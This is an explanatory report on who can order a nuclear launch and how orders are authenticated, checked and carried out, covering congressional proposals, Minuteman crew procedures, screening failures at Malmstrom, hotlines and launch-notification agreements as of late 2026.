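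People often call Perimeter the "Dead Hand". Lewis and Tertrais reserve that name for a Soviet idea that nobody put into practice, and stress that Perimeter has to be switched on and keeps a person in the loop. According to the officers' description, a false missile warning would not be enough to trigger Perimeter, because it needs explosions. However, a single nuclear bomb in Moscow, set off by terrorists or by accident, might meet both conditions by registering as an attack and cutting the links to the general staff. The bunker crew would then have to recognise that this was not a war, with little information and perhaps nobody to ask.

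Perimeter may also make a mistaken launch less likely at an earlier stage, because a Russian leader who trusts that retaliation will happen anyway has less reason to act on a doubtful warning. It is unknown how much Russian leaders trust the system.

### Steps short of launch

Sole authority applies to the use of nuclear weapons, but not to every step toward their use. Lower-ranking people can approve some of these steps, and the number who must agree varies.

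A single headquarters can order the first protective measures, as in June 1980, when bomber crews started their engines. A general increase in alert usually involves more senior people. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, a handful of officials at the White House raised the alert level of American forces worldwide without President Nixon, who by most accounts was asleep. More people took part in that decision than a launch order requires.

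Rules for attacks on satellites are mostly secret. An American president would presumably decide whether to strike another nuclear power's early-warning satellites, but no public rule requires a second person to agree. A 2012 American directive required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences, and a classified 2018 order made it easier to delegate that approval to the defence secretary. The approval requirement depends on someone correctly predicting the consequences, and an operation against an ordinary military network may turn out to affect nuclear forces that use the same network.

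Weaver points out that raising the alert level gives the president less need to launch the silo missiles quickly, because more weapons will survive an attack if bombers are ready to take off and more submarines are at sea. But as Knight-Boyle notes, the adversary may see the same measures as preparation for a strike, and they can increase the risk of accidental or unauthorised use. If the adversary responds by raising its own alert level, officers on the first side may take this as independent confirmation of their original warning, even though their own side's reaction to that warning caused it.

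An attack on warning satellites could do more damage because it is irreversible, and the country that lost them might take the loss as a sign of a coming strike. A cyber intrusion is easier to misread because someone who finds foreign software in a command network may not be able to tell whether it is meant to spy on the network or disable it.

Bombers can return to base and alert levels can be lowered again, so the case for requiring several people to approve attacks on satellites or command networks is stronger than the case for slowing down the measures that protect bombers. The best-known proposals to require a second person's approval cover only orders to use nuclear weapons, so they would not change how any of these other steps are approved.

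### Requiring a second person for first use

In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair, a former launch officer, distinguishes the danger of a president starting a nuclear war without apparent cause from the danger of a president retaliating too hastily. Most proposals deal with the first danger.

| Proposal | Who has to agree | Which orders it covers | What happens if they are unavailable |
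|---|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman | The defence secretary certifies that the order is valid, and the attorney general that it is legal | First use, except "under conditions of enemy attack" | A designated deputy can certify |
| Gronlund and colleagues | The next two officials in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House | Any nuclear use | The president needs only one of them, or can act alone |
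| Markey-Lieu bill | Congress, through a declaration of war that expressly authorises a nuclear strike | First use | The strike cannot go ahead |
| Lewis and Tertrais | Nobody, but the president must consult the vice president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Any nuclear use, if circumstances allow | The president can proceed |

Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, want to prevent the military from carrying out a reckless order, or from refusing a proper one because officers doubt that it is authentic or moral. Certification would give officers a legal reason to resist an uncertified order and more confidence in a certified one. It would also help if an intruder or a rogue aide sent a false order.

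Delay is a weak objection to these rules for first use. A president who is not under attack usually has time to call two officials, although a vote in Congress could take days and would reveal the plan to the enemy. The effect on deterrence is a more serious objection. American allies without nuclear weapons rely partly on the threat that the United States might use its own first, for example if they were losing a conventional war. CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports concerns that limits on the president would make this threat less credible. Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries take states with collective decisions less seriously. Their finding is limited evidence against the concern, because there are few such states and outsiders rarely learn what an adversary believed.

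Gronlund and colleagues warn that a president could fire cabinet members who refused to certify an order, and then fire their replacements, until someone agreed. They prefer the vice president and the Speaker, whom the president can't fire. The Betts and Waxman rule would still be some obstacle, because firing a defence secretary during a nuclear decision would take time and alert others.

Every version with a veto raises a constitutional problem. Knight-Boyle objects that certification would let unelected officials block the elected commander in chief. The vice president and the Speaker are elected, but a veto for the Speaker would give a member of Congress power over a military order. Betts and Waxman reply that certification helps ensure that the military carries out the president's commands properly. This argument is convincing for a check that the order came from the president, but weaker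 for the attorney general's judgement on legality, which could stop an order that the president certainly gave.

Congress has its strongest claim to a say when a nuclear strike would start a war, because the Constitution gives it the power to declare one, and a weaker claim once a war is under way. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Blair called the Markey-Lieu bill a good step but imagined a president making an ill-conceived decision to use nuclear weapons years into a war. The bill partly covers this case, since an ordinary declaration of war would not be enough to authorise a nuclear strike. But once Congress had expressly authorised nuclear use, the president would again decide alone when to strike.

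The bill forbids the government to spend money on an unauthorised first strike. Sirota, in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, sees this as a way around disputes over war powers, because few people question Congress's control of spending. Lewis and Tertrais think Congress has little say over how a president uses forces it has already paid for. A president's lawyers would probably argue that a launch order requires no extra spending, because the money for the missiles and crews is already spent.

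A president might also ignore the law. Finucane and Bridgeman (2026), in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, accuse President Trump of defying Congress over the war with Iran. But a launch requires officers' cooperation, and a statute could influence them even if the president ignored it. An officer who refused the order would be relying on a written rule instead of a personal reading of the law of armed conflict.

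Consultation without a veto avoids most of these objections. It would not stop a determined president, but it might help one who was frightened or badly informed. CSIS's *A Sobering Duty* found that most presidents were horrified by the plans for nuclear use and sought to avoid it. NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* proposes that several departments conduct a full legal review of every prepared option in advance, with approval by the defence secretary. Such a review could remove an illegal option, but it could not establish that a particular crisis justified using one of the others.

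### Requiring a second person for retaliation

Betts and Waxman exempt retaliation from their certification rule so that the rule won't delay it. But a convincing false alarm looks like an enemy attack. If the exemption applies as soon as commanders report incoming missiles, a president who believes a false warning could launch without a second person's agreement. If it applies only after a warhead explodes, the president would need certification to launch on warning, which would cause the delay the exemption was meant to prevent. Knight-Boyle expects disputes over when the exemption should apply.

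The Markey-Lieu bill defines first use as any nuclear attack that takes place before the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that there "has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or an ally. Read literally, this would make launching on warning a first use, since missiles in flight have not yet struck anything. On that reading, the bill would prevent a launch on a false alarm more reliably than requiring a second person to approve the launch, but it would also remove an option that many officials consider important for deterrence. The bill names no substitutes for the two officials if an attack kills them, although people acting in their posts could presumably confirm the strike.

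Gronlund and colleagues would require two officials besides the president to agree to a nuclear attack, even in retaliation. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already tracks everyone in the line of succession so that the war room can find a new president if the current one dies. Gronlund and colleagues argue that the war room could use this system to reach the two officials, even in the ten minutes or less that a launch on warning would allow. The president would choose the attack, and the two officials would only accept or reject it.

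Reaching the vice president and the Speaker quickly would not give them time to think. They would also hear the same briefing as the president. They might notice something the president had missed, such as how few missiles were reported, but any mistake in the briefing would mislead them too.

A veto could also stop a justified response. If each of the two officials independently had a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable or wrongly refusing, the order would fail 19 per cent of the time. If one or both cannot be reached, the proposal lets the president act without them, so an enemy could not prevent retaliation by killing both. An official could still wrongly refuse, and someone in the war room would have to decide quickly when to stop trying to reach people.

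Delay and decapitation matter much less if the president waits and relies on submarines to retaliate. Gronlund and colleagues therefore also want to take the silo missiles off high alert and end launch on warning. Weaver objects that the Minuteman guidance system is designed to run continuously and often fails to restart after maintenance. Weaver also fears that if the United States and Russia both took missiles off alert, they would race to put them back on alert in a crisis, and the first to finish might be tempted to strike.

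Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, describes a compromise called "decide under attack", in which the president orders retaliation during the attack but sets a later time for the military to carry it out. The delay could leave time to cancel the order if no warheads exploded. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt this approach because it creates problems for deterrence and for reassuring allies. It would also create a new danger, since communications might fail before the president could cancel the order.

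### The bills in 2026

Attempts to legislate go back at least to 1972, when Senator William Fulbright tried to forbid nuclear use without a declaration of war, according to Whitlark (2019). Whitlark advises caution about such laws. The current Markey-Lieu bill dates from January 2025. In May 2025 Representative Scott Peters introduced the Nuclear First-Strike Security Act, which would require the defence secretary to certify to Congress that any first-strike order was valid and legal. The Lobby News' *H.R. 8902* dates the bill of that number, on notifying Congress before nuclear use, to September 2022. It therefore lapsed with an earlier Congress, though lists of current proposals sometimes include it.

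Dumbacher reports that few members of Congress have signed on to the bills limiting first strikes, and does not expect the bills to advance in the current political climate. The war with Iran has made the issue more urgent for campaigners. According to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*, Trump said on 15 October 2026 that he would not use nuclear weapons against Iran, but more than 200 groups did not trust his statement after months of threats. They asked Congress to make clear that it does not authorise such a strike.

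The nuclear proposals in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on 19 November, are much more modest. They include reports and briefings from the Pentagon, calls for talks with Russia and China, and a legal basis for an existing risk-reduction centre. None would require the president to get anyone's agreement before a launch. The first-use bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

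## How a launch order is authenticated and carried out

An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, but must prove who is giving the order. Authentication shows that an order comes from someone entitled to give it and that nobody has altered it on the way. It begins with a card, nicknamed the "biscuit", which the president is supposed to carry at all times. According to the Congressional Research Service, the card reportedly bears codes unique to the president. The Pentagon's war room issues a challenge, and the president answers with one of the codes. A caller who only sounded like the president, for instance by using a forged voice, would not have the code.

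Presidents have lost the card that holds their codes. Knight-Boyle recounts that Bill Clinton reportedly lost the codes for months. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card inside, and the FBI recovered it from the rubbish. The story that Jimmy Carter sent the codes to the dry cleaner in a suit pocket is only a rumour. A lost card mostly threatens the "always" side of the dilemma, because a president without it might be unable to prove in time that an order is genuine.

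### The message and its routes

Staff in the war room turn the president's choice into an emergency action message, a coded order to the nuclear forces. Global Zero (2020), the disarmament group that Blair founded, describes it as half the length of a tweet. The message contains the chosen option, the launch time, codes that unlock the weapons, and codes that let crews check that the message is genuine. Mel Lyman, a retired Navy captain, writes in an article for the Naval Submarine League that it has to be so short because the president might have time to approve only one message, which would have to give silo, submarine and bomber crews unambiguous instructions.

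Strategic Command's operations centre in Nebraska can also send these messages. If an attack destroys the fixed command posts, E-4B and E-6B aircraft can take over. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* describes an aircraft that is always ready to take off within minutes. This is probably more accurate than Cortino and Murphy's claim that at least one E-4B is always in the air. The E-6B relays orders to all three forces and can launch Minuteman missiles itself. Its planned successor will only relay orders, and in 2025 Strategic Command was still studying what to do about the airborne command post.

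Orders travel by land line, undersea cable, relay aircraft and satellite. The Department of Defense expects some of these links to keep working despite the effects of nuclear explosions and others to fail for minutes or hours. Having several routes makes an order more likely to arrive, but not more likely to be right. Copies received by satellite and by radio have the same source, so a match between them confirms only that the order came through intact.

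In peacetime the links are very reliable. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that the command had never lost contact with the nuclear forces in 27 months, but that he couldn't effectively explain why the system worked so well. Hayes contrasts this with Ashton Carter's 1987 analysis of how the links would behave in a war. Relay aircraft would fly out of range, batteries would run down and explosions would disturb radio signals, so the chance of getting through would keep changing. Carter thought no single percentage could usefully describe it.

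### Two officers for a vote, two votes for a launch

The crew procedure for the silo-based Minuteman missiles is the best documented. Two officers staff each underground launch control centre. Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, gives the Air Force's account of what they do, and War on the Rocks adds the comparison of codes:

1. The officers receive the message, open a safe and compare the code inside with the one in the message.
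2. If the codes match, they use the unlock code from the message to "enable" the missiles, which makes the missiles ready to accept a launch command. One officer compared this to cocking a pistol.
3. They turn a key and three switches at the same moment, which sends one launch vote.
4. The missiles launch after receiving votes from two separate crews.

Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that, at a demonstration in California in February 2025, two operators had to work the switches in unison, each with both hands. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes an older arrangement at a preserved launch centre, where each officer had a key and the two switches were 12 feet apart. Both designs prevent one person from casting a launch vote alone.

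A crew can send its vote to any number of missiles in its squadron, according to the 20th Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*. A squadron has 50 missiles and five launch centres, each with primary responsibility for ten missiles. To launch without an order, at least four people in two places would have to cooperate, and they would need an unlock code that none of them has until an order arrives. The loss of one crew doesn't prevent an authorised launch, because other crews can supply the two votes. A crew on an aircraft can also cast a vote, or launch the missiles if no crew on the ground can.

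Requiring two votes is a good compromise, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each of five crews has a 1 in 10,000 chance of voting without authority and a 10 per cent chance of being out of action when a real order comes.

| Votes needed | Chance of enough unauthorised votes | Chance of too few crews for a real order |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Two of five | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2,200 |
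| All five | Almost nil | 41% |

The table leaves out the unlock code, which makes an unauthorised launch harder, and the aircraft, which makes an authorised one more certain. It also relies on the crews being independent, which is reasonable for the danger of a rogue crew but not for that of a mistaken order. Every crew checks the same message against matching codes, so they should all reach the same answer. Two votes therefore show only that two crews received and obeyed the order, not that a launch is justified.

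Wiese also reports that several launch centres together can override one that tries to block an authorised launch. This keeps a disloyal or confused crew from disabling part of the force. It also means that a single crew could not stop a launch, even with good reason to doubt the order.

### Submarines and bombers

Many more people must cooperate to launch from a submarine. Before October 1997, by Lyman's account, the message had to have exactly the right format, decode properly, match a sealed authenticator that two people controlled, and make sense in the circumstances. The captain then announced the release of nuclear weapons over the loudspeakers, and the second in command made a similar announcement over a separate telephone system. The missile technicians had to hear both. For years the Navy argued successfully that a launch involving so many people didn't need a lock that only an outside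 code could open.

In 1992 a government commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador, recommended such a lock anyway. Since 1 October 1997 submarine crews have kept the captain's launch key in a safe that they can open only with information from the launch message. The safe has two locks with the same combination, and either one opens it, so one broken lock would not block a valid order.

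Lyman gives two reasons for introducing the safe: the end of the Cold War and greater confidence in orders. The commission that recommended it did not do so for fear of a rogue crew, an idea it dismissed. Separate organisations create and distribute the authenticator and the safe's combination, and the two come together only at the highest level of command. A captain who finds both correct has what Lyman calls "two independent assurances that the message is real". But both depend on the same decision at the top, so the captain cannot tell from them whether the president was misinformed.

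Bomber crews also need a code from outside the crew. According to the Department of Defense, the code unlocks a circuit that otherwise prevents them from using nuclear bombs or cruise missiles. Less is publicly known about how bomber crews divide the work. A bomber may need hours to reach its target, and commanders can call it back during that time, which they cannot do with a missile.

### Where the unlock codes are

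A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. It is meant to stop people who have no order, whereas an obedient crew uses a sealed authenticator to check that an order is genuine. The devices vary among American weapons. Some weapons can disable themselves when someone tampers with them, while strategic missiles and bombers use codes that apply to the whole weapon system.

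A lock of this kind is useful only if the people it is meant to stop don't have the code. Blair claimed that until 1977 the unlock code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros and that every crew knew it. When the House Armed Services Committee asked whether this was true, the Pentagon replied that such a code had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (January 2014).

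Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. According to a technical manual from June 1973, the switches for the code would normally be set to 00000000. The launch checklist had no step for entering a different code. The Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 describes a programme to remove the code from the launch centres and install a new panel that would work only with a code from the launch order. A checklist from March 1978 includes a step for entering that code.

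The documents support Blair's claim that until 1977 the launch centres already contained what a crew needed to unlock its missiles. The lock therefore added very little protection, although an unauthorised launch would still have required more than one officer. The Air Force's denial might be defensible if the zeros were technically a default setting rather than a code, but that distinction would not have made the missiles safer.

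The Air Force added the new lock because the Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by having fewer crews, who would then serve more often and need to sleep on duty. The two-person rule was weaker with one officer asleep, and the lock was meant to compensate. Blair adds that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in violation of the rule. Since the Air Force relaxed one check when it added another, the lock probably improved safety less than it would have if the two-person rule had stayed the same.

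### Screening the people

Everyone who works with American nuclear weapons must first pass a reliability screening. It includes a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of the person's file, a check of their qualifications and an interview. Supervisors keep evaluating people afterwards and remove those who no longer meet the standard. Wiese points out that the screening programme serves both sides of the always/never dilemma, since it is meant to exclude officers who might launch without an order and officers who might refuse a real one.

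The most serious public evidence against relying on screening comes from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where investigators looking into illegal drug use found answers to a monthly proficiency test on missile officers' phones. The U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) reports that the inquiry reviewed 88 cases and confirmed misconduct in 79. The number of officers under suspicion eventually reached 100. The cheating may have gone on from November 2011 to November 2013. The wing's commander resigned, and the Air Force removed nine other leaders for poor oversight, although none of them had taken part.

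Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that most of the 79 officers had sent, received or asked for test answers, and that five had known about the cheating without reporting it. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the missile and bomber forces, said none of them needed help to reach the 90 per cent pass mark. They cheated because their superiors treated any score below 100 per cent as a failure and sometimes decided promotions on scores alone.

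Wilson said the cheating never put the safety or security of the weapons at risk. The inquiry gives no reason to think that these officers would have launched a missile without an order or failed to carry out a real one. But the two-person rule depends on each officer being willing to report the other, and at Malmstrom dozens of officers who had passed the screening kept quiet about the cheating. The pressure for perfect scores was a common cause, because it affected all of them at once. Wilson also acknowledged that fear of failure had kept people from admitting weaknesses, which is dangerous in a system that relies on people to report errors.

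Wilson's investigators found no evidence of cheating at the other missile bases. When a journalist asked whether they had questioned individuals there, Wilson replied that they had put specific questions to focus groups. The defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, ordered an internal and an external review of the nuclear forces. The external review spent 90 days examining Air Force and Navy operations, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015).

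Other lapses were more routine. In April and May 2013, launch officers at two bases left the blast door of their centre open while one of them slept, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *leaving the door open to more scrutiny*. The rules by then allowed one officer to nap, but only with the door closed. Blair cites a list, released under freedom-of-information law, of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013, ranging from equipment failures to deliberate violations of safety rules. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many were trivial, and an organisation that reports its small errors may be safer than one that doesn't.

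### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for about 45 minutes. The launch centres share a communication system and take turns using it. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) quotes an Air Force spokesman's explanation that one centre "didn't wait to take its turn". Contact returned after crews isolated that centre and shut it down.

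The crews saw error messages and warnings that the silos were down, and they couldn't tell from their consoles whether someone had broken in. Security forces spent several hours checking all 50 sites and found no sign of sabotage. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) reported that the base's two other squadrons, with 50 missiles each, kept working.

Officials described the failure as a technical problem rather than a significant disruption. The Air Force told the Associated Press (2010) that it had never lost the ability to launch the missiles, presumably because an aircraft could have launched them. But John Noonan, a former launch officer at the base, told a panel that losing contact with 50 missiles because of one circuit board was "a big deal", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 300 shifts, he had seen contact with a single missile fail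 three or four times.

Both views are partly right. Nothing suggests that an unauthorised launch became more likely, and the fault didn't affect the airborne backup, which was a separate channel. But the five launch centres were supposed to back each other up, and a fault in one of them cut off the whole squadron. The same type of part had failed at two other launch centres in the late 1990s (Pessin, 2010, *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident*). An officer told Wiese that there are "no single points of failure anywhere in the weapon system". That may be true of launching the missiles if the aircraft are included, but in 2010 it was not true of monitoring them from the ground. The public explanations date from the first days after the failure, when a review board was still examining the cause.

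Most modern computers cannot connect to the old equipment, an advantage that officers at the base call "protection through antiquity". This protection will weaken as the Pentagon replaces the equipment. Cortino and Murphy warn that newer systems rely on internet-like networks that may not have been tested for every kind of wartime damage. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress declared in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that the use of AI should not compromise several nuclear safeguards, including the validation of messages from command authorities.

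### A genuine order based on a false warning

None of these checks, from the code on the card to the crews' votes, tests whether the warning behind an order was true. If a false alarm convinces the president to launch, the order still passes all of them because the president did give it.

Better checks that a launch order is valid would not prevent a launch in response to a false warning, and some would make one more likely. Hayes gives an example in which a missile has a 90 per cent chance of working and its crew has an 85 per cent chance of receiving a valid order and acting on it. The chance that the order leads to a working launch is 0.90 × 0.85, or about 77 per cent. Raising the crew's figure to 99 per cent would increase that chance to about 89 per cent, whether or not the attack that prompted the order was real.

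In Blair's timeline, the first missiles launch about five minutes after the president's choice. To stop them, evidence that the alarm was false would have to reach the war room, and a cancellation would have to reach the crews, within that time.

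## Checking with the other side

A president who doubts a warning could ask the country that seems to be attacking. Its government normally knows what it has launched, and it doesn't learn this from American satellites, radars or computers, so contact with it is a separate channel. For example, the chip that failed at NORAD in 1980 could not have affected what Soviet commanders knew about their own missiles. But a government that had attacked would probably lie about it.

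Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much an answer from the other side should change the probability of an attack. In the invented example, alarms from two independent sensors make an attack 91 per cent likely. If an innocent government would deny attacking 99 per cent of the time and a guilty one 90 per cent, a denial lowers the probability only to 90 per cent. A detailed explanation that the president's own sensors can check, such as that a single test missile will come down in a particular part of the ocean, would lower it further. If an innocent government could supply such an explanation in time in 75 per cent of cases, and an attacker could fake one in 5 per cent, receiving one would lower the probability to about 40 per cent. On the same assumptions, receiving no explanation would raise it to 97 per cent, so an unanswered call could make a false alarm more convincing.

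### Why the hotline carries text

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington was still drafting a reply to one Soviet message when a tougher one arrived. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), requires each government to keep its own end working and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. The United States wanted to reserve the link for military crises that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy, according to FAS's *Hotline*.

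The hotline has always carried written messages and was never a red telephone. It began as two teletype terminals, which printed typed messages, joined by a telegraph cable and a separate radio circuit. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013) attributes the choice of text to a lack of telephone technology, but that can't be the whole reason, because a transatlantic cable had carried telephone calls since 1956 and the two governments kept to writing when they modernised the link. Fax machines, which Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) describes as much faster than teletype, also let leaders send maps and charts. The link has carried e-mail since 2008.

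Written messages have advantages in a crisis. Each side writes in its own language, so translators work from exact words. A leader can show a draft to advisers before sending it, and both governments keep a record of what they said.

On 8 June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and aircraft took off from American carriers to help. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where the aircraft were going and why. Soviet forces might have detected the aircraft on their own, but they could not have learned the purpose of the flight from sensors.

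Kosygin's answer came about an hour later, twice the flight time of a missile from Russia. A president with seven minutes to deliberate could send a question but would probably have to decide before anyone had written, translated and delivered a reply. Speech is faster, but both leaders and their interpreters would have to be available. Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline* notes that leaders can probably talk over a separate voice link. The hotline is more useful in a crisis that builds over hours, or after an accident, when one government needs to explain itself before the other retaliates.

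### Notices before a launch

Advance notice avoids the problem of time. Since 1988 the United States and Russia (at first the Soviet Union) have had an agreement to tell each other about every strategic ballistic missile launch. The radio newsletter HamsLive (2026) quotes its terms, which require at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area. The details can be vague, since a notice stays valid for four days and may give the launch area for a submarine launch as a quarter of an ocean.

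Warning crews can compare a launch notice with what their sensors detect. Igor Korotchenko, a Russian military analyst quoted in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*, says the notices help each country's warning system recognise a test. An attacker could send a false notice, but it would account for only one missile on one path, not a second launch or a missile heading for a city.

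The notices pass through nuclear risk reduction centres, which the two countries agreed to create in 1987. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. Staff are on duty around the clock and exchange messages in fixed formats, which makes translation quick. The centres are not meant for negotiation between leaders, and forms designed for planned tests are poorly suited to asking about an unexpected missile. Each centre also has to get the notice to its own country's warning crews. In 1995, Norway's notice, sent by a different route, failed to reach the Russian radar crews.

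A 1971 agreement comes closer to what officers would need during a false alarm. It requires each country to tell the other immediately if its warning system detects unidentified objects or shows signs of interference, when either could create a risk of nuclear war. To comply, a government has to admit that its warning system may be wrong, which it might be least willing to do in a crisis. A separate 1989 agreement provides for advance notice of major exercises with strategic bombers, so that one side's exercise is less likely to make the other raise its alert level.

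The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement from 2002, extends launch notices to far more countries. Its members agree to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. The Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) puts their number at 145. Russia is a member, but Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* (2026) lists China, North Korea, Iran, Israel and Pakistan as non-members. The code doesn't cover cruise missiles.

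### Sharing the warning data itself

In September 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share information from their warning systems. Officials first set up a temporary joint centre because they feared that computers storing years as two digits would misread the year 2000 and disrupt warning displays. From late December 1999 to mid-January 2000, Russian and American officers sat together in Colorado Springs, watching data from American sensors and keeping in touch with Moscow. If a Russian display had falsely shown an attack, the Russian officers could have reported at once that the American screens were clear.

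Presidents Clinton and Putin signed an agreement in June 2000 for a permanent centre in Moscow. Each country would have reported the general class of each missile its sensors detected, the time and place of launch, the direction, and the expected time and area of impact. The centre never opened. The governments disagreed about taxes and legal liability, and later about American missile defences.

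Russia stood to gain most, because its satellite coverage had gaps in those years. A Russian officer with a radar alarm and no satellite watching the launch area could have consulted an American infrared reading. This would have restored dual phenomenology, but the suspected attacker would have controlled the second sensor. If the United States had attacked, it could have supplied false data showing no launch. Shared data about a missile from a third country would be more credible, since neither Washington nor Moscow would have much reason to hide the launch.

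Secrecy makes the trust problem worse. Raw sensor data would reveal how faint a signal a satellite can detect and where its coverage is weak, so governments prefer to share processed reports. But the more a government processes the data, the less the other side can check.

An intruder might also forge a message. The original hotline encrypted each message with a single-use tape of random characters, so an outsider without a matching tape could not have forged one that was readable. Imitating a leader's voice on an ordinary telephone line would be easier. Authentication can prove who sent a message, but a leader who expects an attack may still mistake a genuine reassurance for a trick. Even if a government has sent honest notices about its tests for years, that is weak evidence that its messages would be honest on the day it attacked.

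Hayes would start by sharing warning procedures, and considers this the minimum required by the legal duty to do everything possible to avoid nuclear war. In Hayes's view, the safety of the American system depends partly on adversaries, because each country adjusts its warning and command system to the others' behaviour. The countries also lack a common vocabulary. Strategic Command's 2011 instruction defines "strategic warning" as notice that hostilities may be imminent, which could arrive minutes or days beforehand, while nuclear strategists usually mean something longer-term. An American officer who used the phrase on a call could leave a Russian counterpart unsure whether missiles were already in the air.

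Sharing procedures can also be dangerous. An enemy who knew which readings produced a high-confidence warning would know which ones to fake or suppress. The argument for sharing is therefore stronger for definitions and message formats than for detection thresholds.

### India's accidental launch, March 2022

On 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, into Pakistan. Pakistan's military reported detecting it at 6:43 p.m. local time. It came down near the town of Mian Channu seven minutes later, after flying about 124 kilometres over Pakistani territory. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody.

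India and Pakistan had several ways to communicate, but the formal agreements on notices did not fit this launch.

| Channel | Did it fit the accident? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline between the two armies' directors of military operations | Yes, either side could have called | Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately; no public account shows an Indian call that evening |
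| 2005 agreement on notices of missile tests | No, it covers planned tests of ballistic missiles | India owed no notice |
| 2007 agreement on accidents with nuclear weapons | Probably not, because India treats the BrahMos as a conventional missile | No known notice |
| Public statements | Yes, but slowly | Pakistan announced the incident on 10 March, and India admitted the launch on 11 March |

A call could hardly have helped during the seven-minute flight, because the Indian crew would first have had to realise where the missile was going, report it and find someone with authority to tell Pakistan. It would have been valuable in the hours after impact, while Pakistani commanders were deciding what to do. According to press reports at the time, they prepared a retaliatory strike but held back because something seemed wrong.

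India first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August it dismissed three officers after an inquiry found that they had not followed standard procedures. A government can therefore answer honestly and still be wrong about the cause, because it may need months to find out what its own people did. Early on, India would have needed to say only that the launch was unintended and that crews were securing the other missiles.

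Pakistan had good reasons to doubt that this was an attack. There was one missile, it did not explode, and the two countries were not fighting. Those reasons would have been much weaker during their 2025 war, when a single missile could have looked like another deliberate strike.

### What still operates in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington had not responded to a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's limits informally. The expiry did not end the hotline or the launch notifications agreed in 1988, which rest on separate agreements.

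Both countries have kept using the notices. The United States notified Russia before a Minuteman test in November 2025, according to CGTN's *U.S. conducts intercontinental missile test, notifies Russia in advance* (2025). Russia's foreign ministry confirmed in August 2026 that it still sends notices to Washington on a mutual basis, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). In June, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said the hotlines were working, according to TASS's *Russia says no intention to dismantle elements of strategic stability with US*.

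The two militaries also kept an emergency line open throughout the war in Ukraine, and in February they agreed to resume regular high-level contacts, according to The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends*. Communication on nuclear policy is weaker. Ryabkov said there was no structured dialogue with Washington on strategic stability, and Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, blamed the Trump administration for failing to engage constructively with either Russia or China. On 19 November the leaders of all three countries promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

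The United States and China have no regular arrangement for launch notices, although China has had one with Russia since 2009. A State Department official complained that Washington received only a few hours' notice, with too little detail, before a Chinese submarine fired a long-range missile into the Pacific on 6 July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China gave little notice, detail to US before July 6 missile test*. Another American official later said the notice came two hours ahead at best. China insisted that its notice was sufficient, according to Mint's *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026).

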